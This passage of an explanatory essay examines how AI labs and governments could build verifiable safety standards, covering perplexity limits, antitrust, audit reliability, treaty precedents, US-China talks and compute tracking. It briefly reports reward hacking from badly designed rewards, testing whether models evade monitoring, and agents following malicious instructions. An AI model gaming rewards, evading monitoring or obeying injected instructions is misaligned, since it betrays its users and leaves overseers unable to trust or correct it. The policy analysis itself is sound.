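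The rule is far from finished. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without a verifier, the proposal has no p, and it doesn't include an F either.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives some of the figures, which compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index of general capability:

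| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss reflects only the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results, which can make it far more capable without changing the loss. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

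Pachocki's essay had already conceded that perplexity misses these later gains and that labs use different data, which is a bigger problem for trust. OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal code. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that one can compare the shapes of the two labs' curves but not their heights. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that labs also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the scores.

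A lab can't check whether its rival has stayed within a limit if the rival measures itself on secret data. A neutral body could solve much of this problem by keeping a hidden collection of text, testing every lab's models on it and calculating the loss per character instead of per token. This test would still miss the gains from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including testing the capabilities of fully trained models, testing whether models can evade monitoring, bringing in resident outside auditors, and waiting before using a new model to develop its successor. The waiting period is the easiest to compare across labs, because an auditor can check dates in a log regardless of what data a lab trains on. The standard would still need precise definitions. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety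 research and that the company decides what qualifies.

Both labs gave up some secrecy in this exchange. OpenAI acknowledged that its figures would help competitors understand its position better. Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, the latest far more capable than anything it had on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Disclosures that could help competitors are more convincing than promises, because a lab with no interest in cooperating has less reason to reveal such information.

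But the labs mostly disclosed their capabilities, and that kind of information can speed up a close race. The curves don't show whether either lab follows its safety procedures, so they give each lab little reason to raise q. They may have made each lab think the other was more likely to negotiate seriously, which is useful if talks on a common standard follow. Altman has suggested that such talks could build on the September White House accord.

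### When competition law stands in the way

Rival labs that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act in the US and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbid agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A court might treat an agreement between two labs to hold back their next models for three months like an agreement between two oil companies to pump less oil.

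A concern for safety is not automatically a defence under antitrust law. An American society of professional engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because it implied that competition itself was unreasonable. A standards body can also be liable if companies misuse it. In the 1970s, an employee of a company that made safety devices for boilers helped a committee of a mechanical engineers' society write a letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe. The Court held the mechanical engineers' society liable in 1982. Large AI labs could cause similar harm by writing a standard that only they could afford to meet.

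Competition law permits many ordinary standards. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, everyone can get access to it on fair terms, and compliance is voluntary. An AI safety agreement that binds labs to stop at a threshold fails the last condition, so regulators would have to weigh its benefits against the loss of competition. American companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan.

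Labs take much less legal risk when they exchange test procedures than when they exchange release dates or prices. Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal as one that each lab could use on its own, and separate decisions raise fewer legal problems than a joint promise.

A law that requires every lab to do the same thing avoids most of the difficulty because the labs don't have to reach an agreement. One of Amodei's proposals for legislation would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). Such a law could also set the penalty for defecting that is needed to solve the prisoner's dilemma.

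### When trust is misplaced

Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed training its next model shows how little evidence rivals may have for checking a lab's claims. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic told investors in its October filing about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. The same claim deserves more trust when the company could be penalized for lying about it.

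A lab that trusts a weak audit can do worse than if it had cut corners. Suppose a lab believes that only 30 percent of careless labs pass an audit, when in fact 90 percent do, the same share as careful ones. Its rival passes, so the lab raises q from 0.5 to 0.75 and follows the standard, expecting a score of 3 in the stag hunt. But because careless labs pass as often as careful ones, q should have stayed at 0.5. The lab scores 2 on average, while cutting corners would have scored 2.5. Other people may lose even more if the rival is careless and takes the lead.

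Too little trust can also lead two labs that would otherwise have complied to cut corners, because neither believes the other. Each then scores 2 instead of 4. Better audits reduce both misplaced trust and misplaced suspicion, whereas persuading labs to be more trusting or more suspicious would only replace one error with the other.

Labs could measure how good an audit is by running mock audits, in which a lab deliberately skips a required step to see whether the auditor notices. If auditors missed the fault in six of 20 mock audits, the best estimate of the share of careless labs that pass would be 30 percent. With so few trials, though, the true share could plausibly be as high as 54 percent, and above 45 percent a pass is no longer a good enough reason to follow the standard. If auditors missed the fault in 30 of 100, the plausible maximum would fall to about 40 percent, and a rival that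 started with q at 0.5 could reasonably rely on a pass.

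## How standards can build trust between governments

A lab that lies to an auditor can end up in court, but nobody could make the US or China pay a fine for breaking an agreement on AI testing. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries accept its jurisdiction, and either the US or China could veto an attempt by the UN Security Council to enforce a judgment. The EU's own court can fine member countries, so their success in sharing standards is weak evidence of what two rival powers would do.

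Governments also have more to hide than labs do. A lab keeps its methods from competitors, but a defence ministry may conceal that a project exists. AI laws often exempt military projects. The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions across the jurisdictions it studied. Governments often keep their rules for military AI secret, so an outsider can't tell a country with unpublished rules from one with none.

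Governments also want their own companies to win. Cihon points out that companies that already follow a national standard gain when it becomes the international one. Delegates who argue for a stricter safety test may really be trying to help their own country's companies sell more, and the other delegates know this.

### Definitions first, limits later

Cihon thinks governments can start with shared definitions and measurements, and add obligations later. For AI, they might first agree on a way to measure how much a model helps a beginner break into a power station's computers, without promising what they would do with the result. Cihon also suggests that standard measures of how transparent AI systems are could one day help monitor agreements on advanced AI.

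The main example is the pair of treaties that protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, countries promised to study the ozone layer and share data, but they did not commit to cutting production of any particular chemical. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, they agreed that industrialised countries would halve their use of five CFCs, gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to phase out these CFCs completely. Every member of the UN has now ratified both treaties.

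The Protocol relied heavily on good definitions. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70. It also weights each gas by the damage it does, so a tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. This weighting let countries that used different gases accept the same percentage cut.

However, these definitions appeared in the Protocol, alongside the obligations. The Convention gave countries only a research programme and a place to negotiate, which isn't enough to support Cihon's argument. Other things also changed between the two agreements. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, already facing rules at home, came to favour international limits. The Protocol also put pressure on countries to join, because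 members had to stop importing the gases from non-members from 1990.

Starting with a weak agreement doesn't always lead to a strong one. The same approach has produced much less for the climate. Countries signed a framework convention in 1992 and added binding targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the US never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew from it. Global carbon dioxide emissions are now far higher than in 1992.

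The ozone negotiators had two advantages that AI negotiators lack. CFCs gave no country a military edge, and they escape into air that anyone can sample, while no air sample would reveal a secretly trained AI model. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

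Cihon also mentions nuclear test bans, and one of them fits the argument better. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate didn't approve the treaty for 16 years, partly because American experts disagreed about how to estimate the size of a Soviet explosion from the tremors it caused. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. Two years later the governments agreed on detailed methods of verification, and the treaty took effect. Relations were improving quickly at the time, so the measurements weren't the only reason for this progress, but they settled a technical question that had made it hard to tell cheating from measurement error.

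AI is nowhere near this stage. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals to regulate models trained with more than a certain number of computing operations. The thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a 10,000-fold difference. A tonne of CFC-11 does as much damage today as it did in 1987, but better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, so negotiators would have to keep revising whatever threshold they chose.

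### How inspectors check on governments

Two UN agencies already check how countries manage dangerous technology. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how governments supervise airlines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviews nuclear safety for countries that ask and, separately, inspects nuclear material to check that nobody is diverting it to weapons.

| | ICAO safety audits | IAEA safety reviews | IAEA safeguards inspections |
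|---|---|---|---|
| What they check | Whether a government has aviation laws, trained inspectors and a working system for licensing and supervising airlines | Whether a nuclear plant or regulator follows the IAEA's safety standards | Whether nuclear material is where the country declared it to be |
| Can a country refuse? | Members have agreed to be audited | Yes, by not inviting the reviewers | Most countries would break a treaty by refusing |
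| Who sees the result | The public sees scores and unresolved serious concerns | The host country, and usually the public later | The IAEA's governing board, with a public summary |
| What follows a failure | Other countries may restrict the country's airlines | Recommendations and a follow-up visit | The board can report the country to the UN Security Council |

ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but its member countries can. In early 2015, its auditors found serious problems with how Thailand certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and in December the US downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new routes to the US. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its airlines reapply for their certificates. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017.

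A good audit result doesn't prove that a country's products are safe. The US scores well in ICAO's audits, but its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. ICAO's founding treaty also excludes military aircraft, so even this well-established system covers only civil aviation.

The IAEA's safety reviews depend much more on goodwill, because a government could invite the reviewers, receive polite advice and leave the main problem in place. In 2007 the IAEA's experts suggested that Japan make the independence of its nuclear regulator clearer in law. When the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, the regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced it with an independent body the following year. Nobody knows whether acting on the suggestion would have prevented the accident.

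Nuclear safeguards inspectors have much stronger powers. They weigh and sample nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions later that year. The board had also reported North Korea in 1993, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as having nuclear weapons, including the US and China, and lets them choose which of their civilian facilities to open to inspectors. A similar rule for AI would be useless because it would exempt the two countries that people most want to inspect.

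### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization, based on the ICAO model, that would certify countries instead of companies or individual AI projects. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* describes how the organization would certify compliance with international standards.

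If Canada applied, the organisation's auditors would check whether it required developers to assess dangerous models, employed people who could inspect them, and acted when a developer broke the rules. Canadian officials would inspect the labs, so foreign auditors wouldn't need to see the labs' most valuable secrets. This arrangement is easier for a government to accept than foreign inspectors in its companies' offices, but it gives other countries only indirect evidence about the labs.

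*International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes trade restrictions on countries that fail certification. Certified countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could restrict exports to them of AI inputs such as specialised chips. The Montreal Protocol similarly made it expensive for countries to stay out.

Some evidence suggests that such pressure matters. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list". Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's annual output. But powerful countries have less to fear. In 2016 the task force gave the US the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the US has never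 been on the grey list.

An import ban on AI would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can identify a tank of CFCs, but can't tell whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design a car door. People can also copy a model's weights across a border in minutes. Chips are easier to control because only a few companies make the advanced ones, but the US already restricts sales to China to protect its lead. To reward China for passing an audit, the US would have to give up some of that lead.

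A bigger difficulty is that the system needs both the US and China to take part. Thailand had to satisfy other governments because its airlines needed their airports, but few countries could realistically stop buying goods that American or Chinese AI had helped to design. The proposal would probably work best on smaller countries that might otherwise attract labs with loose rules. That would be useful, but it would do little to build trust between the US and China.

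Scholefield and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, a treaty under which companies above a computing threshold would have their models, security and management audited. An international network of government AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would give other countries much better evidence, but governments would have to let a foreign-dominated network stop their own companies.

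### Agreement on 5G, without trust

Rivals can agree on a standard and still distrust each other, as the history of mobile phone networks shows. Europe and the US used incompatible 3G networks. For 5G, companies from China, the US and elsewhere worked on a single international standard, because phones and equipment that work everywhere are cheaper to make.

Companies competed hard over what went into the 5G standard because they earn royalties when it uses their patents. Cihon cites an estimate that the American company Qualcomm owned about 15 percent of 5G patents and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, about 10 percent. Huawei had a notable success when the standard adopted polar coding, a technique it supported, for control messages between phones and the network. In 2018 the US government stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm because it worried that the deal would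 "leave an opening for China to expand its influence" on 5G standards.

Countries still agreed on a common 5G standard, which supports Cihon's view that rivals can reconcile their positions. But the standard didn't make Western governments trust Huawei. In 2020 the UK ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, even though the equipment followed the standard. Following the standard shows that equipment can connect properly, but not that its manufacturer would refuse an order to spy.

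Political distrust also disrupted the technical work. After the US restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, some American companies weren't sure they could legally discuss technology with its engineers at standards meetings. The government changed its rules a year later to make clear that they could.

In 2019 Cihon judged AI standards to be less political than 5G standards and expected them to affect national industries less, at least in the short term. That is harder to believe now that NIST, the US standards institute, has announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes its aims as strengthening US dominance in AI and promoting American leadership in international standards bodies. A Chinese delegate who reads this has good reason to suspect that American proposals are about more than safety.

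### What governments were doing in late 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US, could help develop common measurements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often using models with weakened or missing safeguards. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allowed testing in classified settings.

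But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no company or federal agency has to act on CAISI's findings. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent head. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Other governments will find it hard to rely on measurements they can't read, from an office that may be under political pressure.

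The administration may leave much of the standard-writing to companies. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Jay Clayton, who leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could write detailed rules quickly, but a foreign government would have even less reason to see those rules as neutral.

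China relies more on national standards. TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, produced detailed safety requirements for generative AI that became a national standard in 2025. For example, a company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which is a process standard, and its service must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, which is a product standard. An American lab could copy the procedure, but it wouldn't accept the list of risks, which includes content that undermines "core socialist values" and so forbids many answers that would be legal in the US.

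The overlap is greater on severe dangers. In September 2025 TC260 helped publish a second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control over AI and the misuse of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. Western labs' safety frameworks cover the same subjects, which would be a more promising place to look for common tests than political content.

The EU has gone furthest in giving AI standards legal force, but EN 18286 is of limited use to China or the US because it depends heavily on EU law.

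Allied governments have made more progress together. In 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of government AI institutes, which has run joint tests partly to find out why testers get different results from the same model. The US and the UK belong to it, but China doesn't. American labs also let the UK's AI Security Institute test their models. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both listed vulnerabilities that the institute had found in recent models. This cooperation is impressive, but the US and the UK had shared military secrets for decades, so they already trusted each other before they shared AI tests.

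ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, offer a wider forum that includes China. In 2025 they launched a shared database of AI standards and held a summit in Seoul, where they promised to give more weight to human rights and to help poorer countries take part. The database can prevent duplicated work, but governments can still choose different standards from it.

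### What the US and China both accept

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best example of a shared process standard. American developers hold certificates for it, and China adopted its text as a national standard in 2024. The committee that wrote it, SC 42, began as a compromise between the United States and China. The American standards body ran its secretariat, and its first chair worked for Huawei.

The standard shows that American and Chinese experts can agree on how a company should manage AI. But neither government can learn much from it about the other's most advanced models, which a certificate may not cover.

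As of early December 2026, the US and Chinese governments had not announced a test of advanced AI that both accept, but they had begun to talk about one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

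If Cihon is right that agreement starts with shared terms, the early signs are mixed. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, without confirming that Xi had agreed to use it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

The next agreement was even less precise. After the leaders met again in November, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other they must be involved before either country launches a "major military operation". The first would cover an AI system that chooses a single target, but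 the second might not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so nobody can look up which version the leaders accepted.

Politics could easily hinder this cooperation. Two days before the November summit, the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. At the summit, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A voluntary exchange of test methods could still happen under that position, but a treaty with inspectors probably couldn't.

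One government can also test another country's models without building any trust. In 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The US commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. CAISI could run the tests without giving China any say in them because DeepSeek publishes its weights. China can't run the same tests on American models whose weights are secret.

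A better first step would resemble the nuclear measurements of 1988. The American and Chinese governments could each test the same open-weight model using an agreed procedure and compare their results. If the Americans found that the model followed malicious instructions 30 percent of the time and the Chinese found 10 percent, the testers could work together to find out why their results differed. Neither country would have to reveal a secret model or promise to act on the results.

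### Declared labs and hidden projects

Even a perfect standard with excellent auditors would cover only the labs that a government declares. Inspectors could confirm that a declared lab tests its models, secures their weights and keeps records, but they couldn't confirm that the country has no other labs.

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear site at Tuwaitha and accounted for the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, partly housed in other buildings on the same site. Countries then negotiated an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. For many countries, the IAEA still concludes only that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use. It draws that conclusion about *all* nuclear material only where the extra agreement is in force and it has found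 no sign of undeclared work.

AI audits would need the same distinction. Suppose the US most fears a secret Chinese military AI project and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that one exists. Auditors then report that five declared Chinese labs fully follow a shared standard. If those labs would have passed whether or not the secret project existed, the report gives the US no reason to change its 30 percent estimate. The audits may still be valuable for what they show about the five labs, since one of them might cause an accident.

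Looking for hidden projects requires different evidence, such as satellite images, electricity use, informants and records of chip sales. How well this works depends on the size of the project. Trager and colleagues suggested regulating models trained with at least 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so about 1,000 of them could reach that threshold in 29 days, and they would fit in an ordinary-looking building. Training a model that needed 100 times as much computing in the same time would take 100,000 chips, which would use about as much electricity as a small city and be much harder to hide.

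A process standard could help a little with this search by requiring every declared data centre to keep a register of its chips and what they are used for. Inspectors could compare the total with import records and the output of domestic factories. If a country had acquired 200,000 H100s and its registers listed only 180,000, the missing 20,000 could train a model at the 10²⁴ threshold in about a day and a half. They might instead be broken, in storage or resold abroad, so the gap wouldn't prove that a secret lab existed, but inspectors would know to ask where those chips were. They would also need to ask about chips that the country's developers rent abroad, which wouldn't appear in its registers.
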